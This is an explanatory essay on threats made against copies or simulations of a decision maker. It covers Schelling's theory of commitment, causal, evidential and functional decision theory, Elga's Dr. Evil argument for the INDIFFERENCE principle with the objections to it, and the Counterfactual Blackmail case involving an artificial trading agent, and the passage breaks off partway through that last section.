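# Threats against copies of a decision maker, and the policy of refusing them

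## What a threat against a copy is, and how it could work

In a threat against a copy, one party announces that it will harm a duplicate or simulation of a decision maker unless the decision maker gives in to a demand. The copy is either a physical duplicate of a person, called the original, or a computer program whose experiences and reasoning match hers. Nobody can yet copy a human being, so the cases about people are thought experiments. Computer programs are easy to copy, which is why part of the literature concerns artificial agents. Both kinds of case raise the questions of whether such a threat gives its maker any power over the original, and whether the original can take that power away by deciding in advance to refuse.

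Suppose a gang has scanned a bank manager's brain and is running a simulation of her. The gang writes to the manager that it will make the simulated woman suffer unless the manager opens the vault by noon. The gang won't touch the manager herself, so why should she care?

The manager may care about the copy for its own sake, as she would about a sister or a stranger held by the gang. This route, which we can call concern, is also how ordinary hostage taking works. For a threat against a copy to work this way, she has to believe that a simulation can suffer and give its suffering some weight, but she need not doubt who she is.

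Or the manager may doubt whether she is the original. If the simulation is good enough, the simulated manager sits in a simulated office reading the same letter, and neither woman can tell from her experience which of the two she is. If the manager is the copy, the threatened pain is her own, so this route, identity, can move even a perfectly selfish person. How far it moves her depends on how likely she should think it is that she is the copy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2002) argued for a principle, INDIFFERENCE, under which she should consider it exactly as likely that she is the copy as that she is the original.

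The simulated woman's reason to comply depends on whose refusal the gang punishes. If it punishes her for her own refusal, she protects herself by opening her simulated vault. If it punishes her for what the real manager does, her choice has no effect on her fate and is linked to it only because the two women will probably answer alike. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over whether a link like that should count in a decision.

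In the last route, the gang uses the copy to predict the manager's answer. Before writing to anyone, it shows the simulated manager a simulated letter. It sends the real letter if she opens the vault and tries another bank if she refuses. The threatened harm could fall on anybody, including the manager. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) treated simulation as the model case of predicting a choice, in which someone builds a replica of the person, puts it in a replica of the predicament, and sees what it does. His replicas could be atom-for-atom duplicates, but also patterns of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, so a copy used for prediction need not feel anything.

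Every case below relies on one or more of these routes, and a target can block one without blocking the others. A manager who cares nothing for simulations won't be moved by a threat to harm them, but she may still wonder whether she is one. Proof that she is the original would settle that worry, but it wouldn't stop the gang from predicting her.

### What any threat needs

Whatever the route, a threat against a copy is still a threat, and the classic account of those is by the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He defined a threat as the assertion that one will do, if the other party misbehaves, something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. This separates threats from warnings. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway; if he announces that he will shoot, he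 is making a threat. (The line between a threat and an offer is harder to draw, and matters most when the hostages are simulated.)

To have leverage over the manager, the gang needs her to hear the threat, believe it, care about the harm, and expect that giving in will prevent it. Schelling pointed out that a kidnapper who cannot reach the victim's relatives can expect no ransom, and he made the "perhaps impractical suggestion" of a law that would immediately lock up the victim's family and friends so that the kidnapper had nobody to bargain with. He also noted that a threat of destruction deters only if it carries an implicit promise of no destruction for those who comply. That promise looks unusually weak when the hostage is a program, because the manager has no obvious way to check that the gang has spared the simulation or that it has not kept another copy.

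A little arithmetic shows how the conditions fit together. Let *C* be what it costs the manager to comply and *H* the harm as she weighs it. Let *p* be the chance that the gang does the harm after a refusal, and *q* the chance that it does the harm even though she complied. Refusing then costs her *pH* on average and complying costs *C + qH*, so complying is the better choice when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

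With a harm of 100 and a cost of 30, she should open the vault if *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, because opening it reduces the expected harm by 50, which is more than the cost. If *q* rises to 0.4, the reduction is only 20 and she should refuse, even though the gang is still as likely to punish a refusal. Under concern, *H* is how much she minds the copy's pain. Under identity, when the gang punishes the copy for the copy's own refusal, *H* is her own pain multiplied by the probability that she is the copy. The cost of complying is also lower in that case, because she loses no money if the vault she opens is simulated.

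The hardest part of making a threat is usually getting the target to believe it. In Schelling's analysis, the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat either before the event or after it. Once the manager has refused and noon has passed, the gang gains nothing by hurting the simulation, so she has no obvious reason to expect it. The threatener needs a way to commit himself in advance to an act he will later prefer to skip. Schelling's candidates include staking a reputation on it, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on following through. The threatener can also destroy his own power to stop, like a driver who speeds up until he can no longer brake and leaves the other driver the last chance to avoid the crash.

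In each of these cases the threatener gains by giving something up. As Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $16,500 would now cost him $21,500, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also noticed that the seller can get around this by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet.

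Targets can bind themselves too. Schelling's example is the time lock on a bank vault. A manager who cannot open the vault before morning has fewer options than one who can, but she is safer because a robber gains nothing by threatening her. The lock would also work against our gang, whichever way its threat is meant to work. However much she loves the copy, she cannot save it by opening the vault. If she is the copy, the simulated vault is locked too. And if the gang runs the simulation to predict her, it will see that she cannot open the vault.

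A target's commitment to refuse a threat can protect her only if she makes it before the threatener commits himself. Schelling observed that the threatener cannot deter a target who has already committed, and that committing himself would only make the mutual damage certain. Once he has committed himself, however, she gains nothing by acting stubborn or being out of town when his messenger arrives. Schelling thought that real obstinacy or disbelief may be the most convincing defence, but that both sides lose if it fails to impress the threatener and he commits himself anyway.

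### Three theories and a game against oneself

A time lock is hardware. Whether a decision to refuse can do the same job depends on how a person's choice bears on what her copies and predictors do, and decision theorists disagree about that. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the disagreement with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The paper was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the safety of advanced AI. The players are identical and deterministic, and both know it. Each cares only about its own payoff, which rules out concern for the other. The table lists the original's payoff before the copy's.

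| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Original cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Original defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The original cannot causally affect what the copy does, so a follower of CDT assigns a fixed probability *p* to the copy's cooperating and uses it to calculate the expected payoff of each act. Cooperating gives her 2*p*, and defecting gives her 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so she defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

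Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the original learned that she had cooperated, she would know that the copy had too, and could expect 2. If she learned that she had defected, she would know that she was getting 1. So she cooperates. The copy need not be perfect; if it matches her choice nine times in ten, cooperating is worth 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2. With these payoffs, the two acts break even when the copy matches her three times in four, but other payoffs can make the threshold much lower. In Lewis's version, each player may take a thousand dollars, and gets a million if and only if the other player doesn't take his thousand. EDT then favours leaving the thousand if the replica matches the player's choice more than 50.05 per cent of the time, on average, so even a rather bad copy can be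 enough to make the theories disagree.

Lewis accepted that players who leave their thousand will probably get their million, but still thought it rational to take the thousand, however alike the two players are and however certain they are of choosing alike. His reason was that neither player's choice affects the other's, so each is a thousand dollars better off taking the thousand whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the underlying principle that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than a sign of one. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the causal reasoner is comparing outcomes that cannot happen, because in a game against an identical copy it is logically impossible for one player to cooperate while the other defects.

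*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both. Under FDT, one should choose the output that would be best if one's decision procedure gave it wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to the same sum. A follower of FDT treats the original and the copy as two places where one computation happens, asks what would follow if that computation produced "cooperate", and cooperates.

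EDT and FDT agree in this game for different reasons, but they disagree in another case. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and, separately, gives them cancer. On the standard version of EDT, a person should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, and so probably cancer too. Yudkowsky and Soares think she may as well smoke, and so do followers of CDT. Whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her choice or a copy of her reasoning, so abstaining would not make her any less likely to have it.

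FDT relies on an odd kind of "what if". A fixed procedure given a fixed input can produce only one output, so asking what would happen if it produced another is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since people seem to cope with questions of this sort. The difficulty may be more serious when the copy is imperfect, because then somebody has to say how much two procedures can differ and still count as the same one.

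### Judging an act and judging a policy

Even an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would want to change how it makes decisions if it could do so before being copied. Soares and Fallenstein imagine such an agent that can rewrite its own program and knows it will soon play against its copy. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before the copying, the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2. If it leaves its program alone, it will get 1. By CDT's causal standard, it should make the change. Now suppose the agent gets the same chance only after the copying. It can no longer causally affect the other player's program, so it leaves its own alone and gets 1, even though its preferences and decision theory are the same as before.

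The difference is between judging an act and judging a policy, which is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it may meet. An agent judging an act asks what is best to do given its current situation. If it judges policies instead, it compares how well each rule does over all the situations that might arise, taking into account how often each would arise under that rule, and then follows the best rule.

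Suppose the manager loses 30 if she opens the vault and 100 if she refuses, because this gang always carries out its threats. Once she has the letter, opening is the better act. To compare policies, suppose also that a manager who would open gets a threat every second year, and one who would refuse gets a threat only one year in twenty. Then the first loses 15 a year on average and the second loses 5. But if both get a threat every second year, the one who refuses loses 50 a year, and refusing is much the worse policy. With these invented figures, refusing is the better policy only if it cuts the number of threats to below three tenths of what a compliant manager would receive.

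That drop depends on gangs learning that the manager would refuse, whether by reputation, from a visible device like the time lock, or by running a copy of her. A gang that runs a copy can pick her out as an easy victim if she would give in, but it can also learn that she would refuse without her having to announce it.

More than one of the three theories can be stated in terms of policies. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of CDT that picks the policy with the best causal effects and then acts on it. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state FDT in terms of policies, though their paper mostly compares acts. People disagree about whether a policy one would have been glad to adopt beforehand still gives one a reason to follow it once the bad situation has arrived, if one never actually bound oneself to it. Yudkowsky and Soares say it does, because if it is rational to precommit to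 something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They expect followers of FDT to resist blackmail on these grounds. Some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce according to Yudkowsky and Soares, accept that the rational choice can change over time. On their view, the manager can be right to wish she had bound herself last week and also right to open the vault now that she has the letter.

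## Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The bank manager might have given in because she felt sorry for her copy, but Dr. Evil, the villain of Elga's paper, feels sorry for nobody, so a threat against his duplicate can only work by making him doubt who he is. He sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) can't reach him, so it sends him a letter explaining that it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same letter. If Dup goes through the motions of deactivating the station and surrendering within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well; otherwise it will torture him.

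Elga stipulates that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages, and that Evil knows this. Evil therefore has no reason to doubt that Dup exists, that the PDF will torture Dup if he doesn't surrender, or that it will spare him if he does. Such doubts would weaken most threats against copies. In the notation of the bank example, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. The PDF also punishes Dup for what Dup himself does, so Dup has an ordinary selfish reason to surrender. The only remaining question is how confident the man reading the letter should be that he is Dup.

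Elga contrasts two ways Evil might reason. He might think: Dup is in exactly the state I am in now, so I can't be sure I'm not Dup. My plans aren't worth the risk of torture, so I should surrender. Or, before any letter arrives, he might think: I know that I'm Dr. Evil and that my station is safe. If somebody makes a duplicate of me, I should stay certain of who I am. The duplicate will be just as certain, and wrong, but that's his bad luck. Elga argues that only the reasoning that ends in surrender is correct.

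Elga begins with O'Leary, who is spending the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he can't tell which waking it is, because he would remember no previous one in either case. At 9:00 p.m. he was sure that no other moment felt just like the one he was in. Now he thinks that two moments feel like this one, and that in one of them his memory misleads him. Evil is in the same position once he has read the letter. He remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but so does Dup, who never did. Elga thinks Evil can go on trusting these memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, while doubting that it happened to *him*. A person with a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear could likewise be sure that somebody once held such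 a bear and that she never did.

### From doubt to equal credence

So far this shows only that Evil should be unsure. To say how unsure, Elga uses centred worlds. A centred world is a complete possible world with one person marked as "me" and one time marked as "now". Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. INDIFFERENCE is the principle that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief.

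Elga distinguishes INDIFFERENCE from a much stronger principle, which he labels ABSURD-CLAIM-THAT-I-DON'T-ENDORSE. The stronger principle drops the requirement that the two predicaments belong to the same world, so you would have to consider it just as likely that you are a brain in a vat in some quite different world as that you are a person reading a page. INDIFFERENCE applies only within a world and leaves open how likely each world is. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), which endorses Elga's reasoning, stresses this limit in the case of Sleeping Beauty. She wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and at the second waking she doesn't remember the first. INDIFFERENCE makes the two tails wakings equally likely, but it doesn't by itself make the heads waking as likely as either of them. For the same reason, if Evil thought the PDF was probably bluffing,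 he could stay fairly confident that he was on the moon.

Elga's argument for INDIFFERENCE is about a man called Al, who knows that researchers will duplicate him in his sleep. The next morning, Al and the duplicate wake up in states that neither can tell apart. Elga wants to show that, on waking, Al should be exactly 50 per cent confident that he is Al.

He first adds a coin toss that seems to have nothing to do with it. While Al sleeps, the researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. The toss makes no difference to the duplication, so whatever Al should believe about who he is in this version, he should also believe in the original one. But now there are four predicaments he could be in: heads and he is Al (*HA*), heads and he is the duplicate (*HD*), tails and he is Al (*TA*), or tails and he is the duplicate (*TD*). Elga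 makes three claims about the waking man's credences:

1. *P*(heads) = 10%.
2. *P*(heads, given *HA* or *TA*) = 10%.
3. *P*(heads, given *HA* or *TD*) = 10%.

Claim 1 holds because Al knew the coin's bias and has learned nothing since about how it landed. Claim 2 holds because he would learn nothing about the coin by finding out that he is Al. Elga regards both claims as uncontroversial but accepts that claim 3 is controversial.

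By the definition of conditional probability, claim 2 makes *HA* ÷ (*HA* + *TA*) equal to 10 per cent, and claim 3 makes *HA* ÷ (*HA* + *TD*) equal to 10 per cent. The fractions have the same numerator, so their denominators must also be equal, which means *TA* = *TD*. By claim 1, the two tails cases total 90 per cent, so each is 45 per cent. Claim 2 then makes *HA* 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for *HD*.

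| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 5% | 5% |
| **Tails** | 45% | 45% |

The columns both add up to 50 per cent, as INDIFFERENCE requires.

To defend claim 3, Elga changes the experiment to a case he calls Coma. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they let the duplicate wake and put Al into a coma. Whoever wakes up can be sure that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is the condition in claim 3. Elga says that whoever wakes should be 10 per cent confident that the coin landed heads. Al knew the night before that somebody would wake up feeling just like this whichever way the coin fell, so he learns nothing new about the coin by waking up.

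Elga thinks it is plainly wrong to object that the waking man remembers being Al, and so should trust his memory and conclude that the coin landed heads. By that reasoning, he should sit up and announce with relief that he has made it. Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke would say so, even though nine times out of ten the speaker would be the duplicate. For readers who doubt that Coma matches the condition in claim 3, Elga describes a variant in which both men wake and the researchers put one of them into a coma five minutes later. Shortening the delay shouldn't change what the man left awake thinks about the coin, and with no delay the case is Coma.

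### When Evil should surrender

INDIFFERENCE gives Evil an even chance of being Dup. Elga concludes that Evil should surrender, but doesn't put numbers on the stakes. The following calculation, which is not in his paper, shows how whether Evil should surrender depends on those stakes.

Let *L* be what the real Evil loses by surrendering, *T* the harm of being tortured, and *N* the number of duplicates that the PDF has made. There are *N* + 1 people reading the letter, and each should think himself equally likely to be any of them. If Evil refuses, he expects to lose *T* with probability *N* ÷ (*N* + 1). If he surrenders, he expects to lose *L* with probability 1 ÷ (*N* + 1). So a self-interested Evil should surrender when

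*N* × *T* > *L*.

With one duplicate, he surrenders if torture would be worse for him than giving up his plan. If he values the plan ten times as much as he fears torture, the PDF needs eleven duplicates. However much he values the plan, the PDF can make him surrender by creating enough duplicates.

Unfortunately for the Earth, Evil can make copies too. Suppose that before the letter comes he has installed *M* brains in vats in his battlestation, each with experiences that match his own, and each due for torture if it surrenders. Now the reader of the letter could also be one of these brains, and surrendering would be dangerous for him if he were. He should surrender only when

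(*N* − *M*) × *T* > *L*.

Each brain cancels out one of the PDF's duplicates. If the plan is again worth ten times the torture, two hundred brains raise the number of duplicates the PDF needs from 11 to 211. Elga notes that the PDF could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Evil with millions. He calls this a "brain race", a term he credits to Stephanie Lewis, and admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on one. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* also describes it as somewhat unsettling that INDIFFERENCE favours situations where we have many duplicates.

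The race would also harm the copies. If Evil has two thousand brains and the PDF has a thousand duplicates, he and the duplicates all refuse. The PDF then carries out its threat and tortures a thousand people who remember being Dr. Evil but did none of the things he did.

Evil believes in the brains only because he remembers installing them. This may seem to rule out his defence, since if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he is the man who installed them and not one of the brains. Elga replies, as he did about Evil's childhood, that the memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil installed the brains, but not that the person remembering it is Dr. Evil.

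*Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) describes a stranger way out of the race. A centred world is completely specific, so it includes facts such as the exact half-life of every element. Suppose somebody tells Evil that a new element has a half-life between one and two nanoseconds. He has no reason to favour any of the infinitely many possible values, so he gives each one a credence of zero, and does the same for every centred world that includes it. He then gives all similar centred worlds equal credence, however sure he is that he is on the moon. To rule this out, Elga needs a stronger principle that also covers less specific descriptions, such as "the one on the moon". Weatherson thinks Elga should accept it, since it would be odd if ignorance about an element could free Evil from the threat.

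The calculation also depends on Evil's values. It assumes that Dup loses nothing by surrendering, which is right if Evil wants to enjoy his triumph in person. But suppose he is a fanatic who wants the Earth destroyed whoever he turns out to be. If he follows causal decision theory, the formula stays the same, because Dup's surrender has no effect on the bomb. If he follows evidential or functional decision theory, he counts the loss *L* in full, because he and the real Evil decide alike, so his surrender means the plan is lost even if he is Dup. He therefore surrenders only when *N* ÷ (*N* + 1) × *T* > *L*. If he values the plan ten times as much as he fears torture, no number of duplicates will make him surrender.

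### Does subjective sameness settle the evidence?

Elga's argument depends on Evil and Dup being in the same position to judge who they are. Weatherson points out that on some theories of evidence, they aren't. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what she knows. The real Evil may know that he is on the moon, while Dup can't know this about himself because it is false, so their evidence may differ. John Campbell holds that two people looking at duplicate coffee cups in duplicate prison cells have different experiences, since each is seeing a different cup. On Campbell's view, Evil's predicament and Dup's are not similar in Elga's sense, so INDIFFERENCE doesn't apply.

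Weatherson doesn't think this is devastating, because Elga surely rejects both theories, but it does limit who will accept the principle. It also gives Evil less comfort than it seems to, because even if his evidence differs from Dup's, Dup will also think his own evidence is better, and will refuse just as confidently before the PDF tortures him.

Weatherson also asks how alike two predicaments have to be. He imagines a woman called Dakota and her many duplicates in cells whose colours change gradually round the colour circle, so that neighbouring cells look the same. If Dakota must think she is equally likely to be in either of two neighbouring cells, she must think she is equally likely to be in any of the cells, even though she can see that her walls are green. He accepts a repair that counts two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same other predicaments.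 The repair doesn't affect Elga's case, but it means a threatener still needs an exact copy and can't use a chain of near copies instead.

### Infinitely many duplicates

A more serious objection to INDIFFERENCE concerns cases with infinitely many duplicates. In Weatherson's story, Dr. Evil has accidentally made infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan. He has written a serial number in invisible ink on every left leg, starting with 0 for the original. By INDIFFERENCE, every number should be equally likely to be Morgan's. If each had any probability above zero, the total would be infinite, so each must have probability zero. The probabilities then add up to zero, but Morgan is certain that she has one of the numbers, so the probability of that is one. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability of at least one of a countable list of mutually exclusive possibilities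 is the sum of their probabilities.

Someone could give up the rule, as the statistician Bruno de Finetti did. It rules out an even distribution over the whole numbers, and he thought such a distribution could be reasonable. Weatherson tries to show that they would also have to give up the principle that a credence should equal *x* if it would be *x* on every possible answer to some question. In his example, Evil has also made all the Morgans immortal, and every fifty years he wipes their memories and writes the number of wipes so far on their right legs. Suppose Morgan's left number is 57. Only 58 possible right numbers are 57 or less, and infinitely many are bigger, so INDIFFERENCE makes her certain that her right number is bigger. The same goes for any left number. But if she starts from her right number, the same reasoning makes her certain that her left number is at least as big. She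 can work all this out without looking at her legs, so the principle would require her to be certain of both. Weatherson finds the principle more plausible than INDIFFERENCE.

Weatherson argues that the mere possibility of infinitely many duplicates causes trouble for INDIFFERENCE, even though nobody will ever make that many. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on 6. Otherwise Evil will tentatively release him, make two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and tell them the same story. Evil will then roll again, torturing both duplicates on a 6 and making two more duplicates of each on any other roll, and so on. (If the die never lands on 6, which has probability zero, Evil brings everyone back and tortures them all.) Going by the die, Odysseus puts his chance of torture at 1 in 6. But he can also work out what share of the people in the game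 Evil tortures. If the first roll is a 6, there is only one Odysseus, and Evil tortures him. If the game ends a round later, Evil tortures two out of three, and a round after that, four out of seven. The share is always above half, so INDIFFERENCE seems to make his chance of torture more than 1 in 2.

This is a real problem for anyone who wants INDIFFERENCE to be a universal law of rational belief, but it helps Dr. Evil less. He knows exactly how many duplicates there are, and equal credences obey all the ordinary rules of probability whether there is one duplicate or a thousand. He could accept the principle for known finite numbers, suspend judgement about other cases, and still fear the PDF.

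### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson's main theoretical complaint does apply to a single duplicate. He relies on a distinction that the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight drew between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has a good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Keynes thought nobody has a similar reason to assign a particular probability to a claim about the price of copper twenty years ahead. Weatherson thinks Al's question about who he is resembles the one about copper, so he objects to using INDIFFERENCE to derive a precise guide to action from Al's ignorance.

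Weatherson would let Al have a range of probabilities instead of a single number, for example from 0.2 to 0.8 for being Al and the same for being the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without giving either one half. It also blocks Elga's argument at claim 3. In Coma, the coin landed heads if and only if the waking man is Al, so Weatherson expects vagueness about the man's identity to make the probability of heads vague too. He gives the example of Mack, who rolls a die to choose which horse to bet on in a six-horse race. Jane knows his method but nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that his die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Weatherson thinks she should now be as vague about the die as she was about the horses. Elga argued that Al has no reason to move from 10 per cent, and Weatherson answers that this doesn't give Al a reason to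 stay there.

It isn't obvious that the vagueness should spread in that direction. If Mack had used a die that nearly always lands on 2, news of his win would be good evidence that horse 2 had won, and Jane would do better to become more definite about the horse than less definite about the die. Weatherson also suggests that, for all Al knows, his thoughts and sensations on waking could be evidence about who he is. But the duplicate has the same ones, so it is hard to see how they could make either identity more likely.

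Even if Weatherson is right, his objection makes the threat harder to measure but does little to weaken it when the harm is large. Suppose there is one duplicate and torture is ten times as bad as surrender. Simple arithmetic, which comes from neither philosopher, shows that surrendering is better if the probability of being Dup is above 1 in 11. Every number from 0.2 to 0.8 is above that, so Evil should surrender whichever he uses. The probabilities in his range support different choices only if the range extends below 1 in 11, and even then he has no positive reason to refuse. If he compares the worst outcome of each choice, he will still surrender.

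### The charge of circularity

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) note in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that Bradley has defended INDIFFERENCE against Weatherson. They make a different objection, arguing that Elga's defence of claim 3 assumes what he is trying to prove. Elga thought that the man who wakes in Coma has neither gained nor lost information about the coin. Azhar and colleagues think he has done both. He used to know that he was Al and no longer does, and he now knows that who he is depends entirely on the coin.

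To see why that matters, let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al before he takes account of the fact that only one man has woken. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads on waking in Coma should be

0.1*a* ÷ (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

If *a* is 0.5, this comes to 10 per cent, as Elga claimed. If *a* is 0.9, it rises to 50 per cent, because a man who is nearly sure that he is Al should take his own waking as a sign that the coin landed heads. Claim 3 therefore holds only if *a* is 0.5, which is what Elga set out to prove. If Al puts the corrected figure into Elga's algebra, he gets back the value of *a* he started with, and no contradiction arises.

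Elga told Azhar and colleagues by email that he could avoid the circle by treating claim 3 as an undefended premise, provided that it is appealing in its own right. They agree that this would work logically, but they don't find the claim appealing. They still think it reasonable to give Al and the duplicate equal credence when there is no reason to favour either, and they accept that Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. But they deny that anything forces him to. He can consistently insist that he is 99 per cent likely to be on the moon. Even then, with one duplicate, he should surrender if the torture is more than 99 times as bad as the loss.

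*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) points out that the laws of probability don't imply INDIFFERENCE, so any defence of it needs a further assumption. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, start from the idea that one's credence in being a particular one of several observers with identical experiences shouldn't depend on the state of the environment. A strengthened version of this principle yields INDIFFERENCE for Dr. Evil, though they admit that the proof is so quick it may make readers doubt the principle.

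Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that no fact could make such principles correct. We have reason to give the slots on a roulette wheel equal probabilities because a symmetrical physical process selects one of them. No process assigns "me" to Evil's body or to Dup's. There is a man on the moon and a man in the lab, and once we have described both there are no further physical facts. Adlam thinks Elga's argument fails for the same reason. In Coma, a real coin decides who wakes, so ordinary probability applies. When both men wake, nothing has decided which of them is "me", so Elga isn't entitled to carry over the answer from Coma.

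The philosopher Builes defended a close relative of INDIFFERENCE by pointing out that someone who favours being the original knows that his twin, with the same evidence, favours the same thing about himself, so the two must disagree. Adlam replies that disagreement suggests irrationality only if there is one correct answer to find. If she is right, Evil may believe whatever he likes about which man he is, as long as his credences are coherent. This would remove the argument that he must surrender without giving him a reason to refuse, so his choice would depend on what he cares about.

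### Binding oneself before the letter

Evil might have gone through his confident reasoning *before* the letter came, when there were good reasons to accept it. Suppose that yesterday he could have fitted his battlestation with a lock that makes surrender impossible, like the time lock on the bank vault. Suppose also that surrender would leave him worse off by 10 units and torture by 100. Yesterday he knew who he was and didn't care what happened to duplicates. He would have fitted the lock, because it would spare him the loss of 10 if the PDF ever tried its trick and would have no downside for him, since the PDF would only torture somebody else.

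Then the PDF builds its replica, including the lock, and sends the letter. By INDIFFERENCE, the man reading it has an even chance of being Dup. With the lock in place he expects to lose 50, and without it he could surrender and expect to lose 5, so the key would now be worth up to 45 to him. Yet nothing he has learned need surprise him. Evil could have foreseen the PDF's whole plan yesterday and fitted the lock anyway, knowing that he would regret it today.

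The lock works perfectly for the man who fitted it. He keeps his plan, and nobody tortures him. The regret arises because he no longer knows that he is that man. When an agent bound itself to cooperate before being copied, the copy gained too. Here the original gains at the copy's expense. Even without a lock, an Evil who took Yudkowsky and Soares's advice would refuse, as though he had bound himself. But if he is Dup, he will be accepting torture for a plan that will benefit somebody else. (The PDF might never have written if it had known about the lock, but that is a different reason for refusing, which belongs with the blackmailer who predicts the answer.)

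The conflict disappears if Evil already counts the duplicate's future as possibly his own. Suppose that yesterday he gave weight *w* to what would happen to the duplicate and 1 − *w* to what would happen to the man on the moon. He would then have wanted to be able to surrender if

*w* × *T* > (1 − *w*) × *L*.

If his credence in being Dup after the letter is also *w*, he wants to surrender under the same condition as before. With one duplicate and equal weights, that condition is that torture is worse than surrender. With the figures above, he would not have fitted the lock, so he would not have come to regret it.

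It isn't obvious why a selfish man would care about a duplicate in that way. Al doesn't in Elga's coma story, where he has trouble getting to sleep because the duplicate will probably be the one who wakes. But on some views of personal identity, his worry is misplaced. *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) considers the view that people with identical minds are one person with several bodies. If the PDF has made two copies on Earth, Evil has three bodies, and when he opens the door he will split into one man who sees the moon and another, with two bodies, who sees the Earth. The paper argues that this view gives the same credences as INDIFFERENCE, which in this case assigns two thirds to seeing the Earth. On this view, the torture chamber is in Evil's own future, so a lock that condemned the man inside it would no longer seem harmless to him.

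If Evil cares only about the original, he has to act early to bind himself while he is still certain that he is the original. Sebens and Carroll imagine that the PDF tells him it is scanning his laboratory now and will make the replica next week, and that nothing can stop it. No duplicate exists yet, but Evil should already wonder whether he has the date wrong, because his duplicate will have this same experience next week. So he can lose his certainty as soon as he hears of the plan.

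Adlam's view would let Evil avoid the conflict without caring about duplicates at all. She thinks that, for practical purposes, a credence about which of several identical observers one is amounts to how much one cares about each of them. She borrows a case in which a person's five copies receive food in proportion to the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each bets on her own number before she can find out how heavy she is. If the copies want as many of them as possible to win, they should all bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should bet on 10, and Adlam sees nothing irrational in that. If Evil gave duplicates no weight yesterday, he could keep giving them none today, act as if he were certainly on the moon, and refuse without regret. This would be consistent, but he would have to stop caring what happens to the man reading the letter if that man is Dup,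 and a selfish man with ten minutes to decide will find that difficult.

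## The blackmailer who predicts the answer

The Philosophy Defense Force wrote to Dr. Evil without first finding out how he would respond. A more careful blackmailer would find out, because a failed threat can be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a blackmailer in a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher with a reputation for honesty gets hold of its source code and can use it to predict perfectly what the agent would do. He has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent can stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse, so he will release it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

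The threat is credible because the virus, once released, will go off unless the money arrives, whatever the researcher would prefer by then. But a refusal would hurt him as much as his victim, so he needs to know the answer before he asks. To find out, he could run a copy of the agent and show it the message, as the gang did with the bank manager, or he could study the program without running it.

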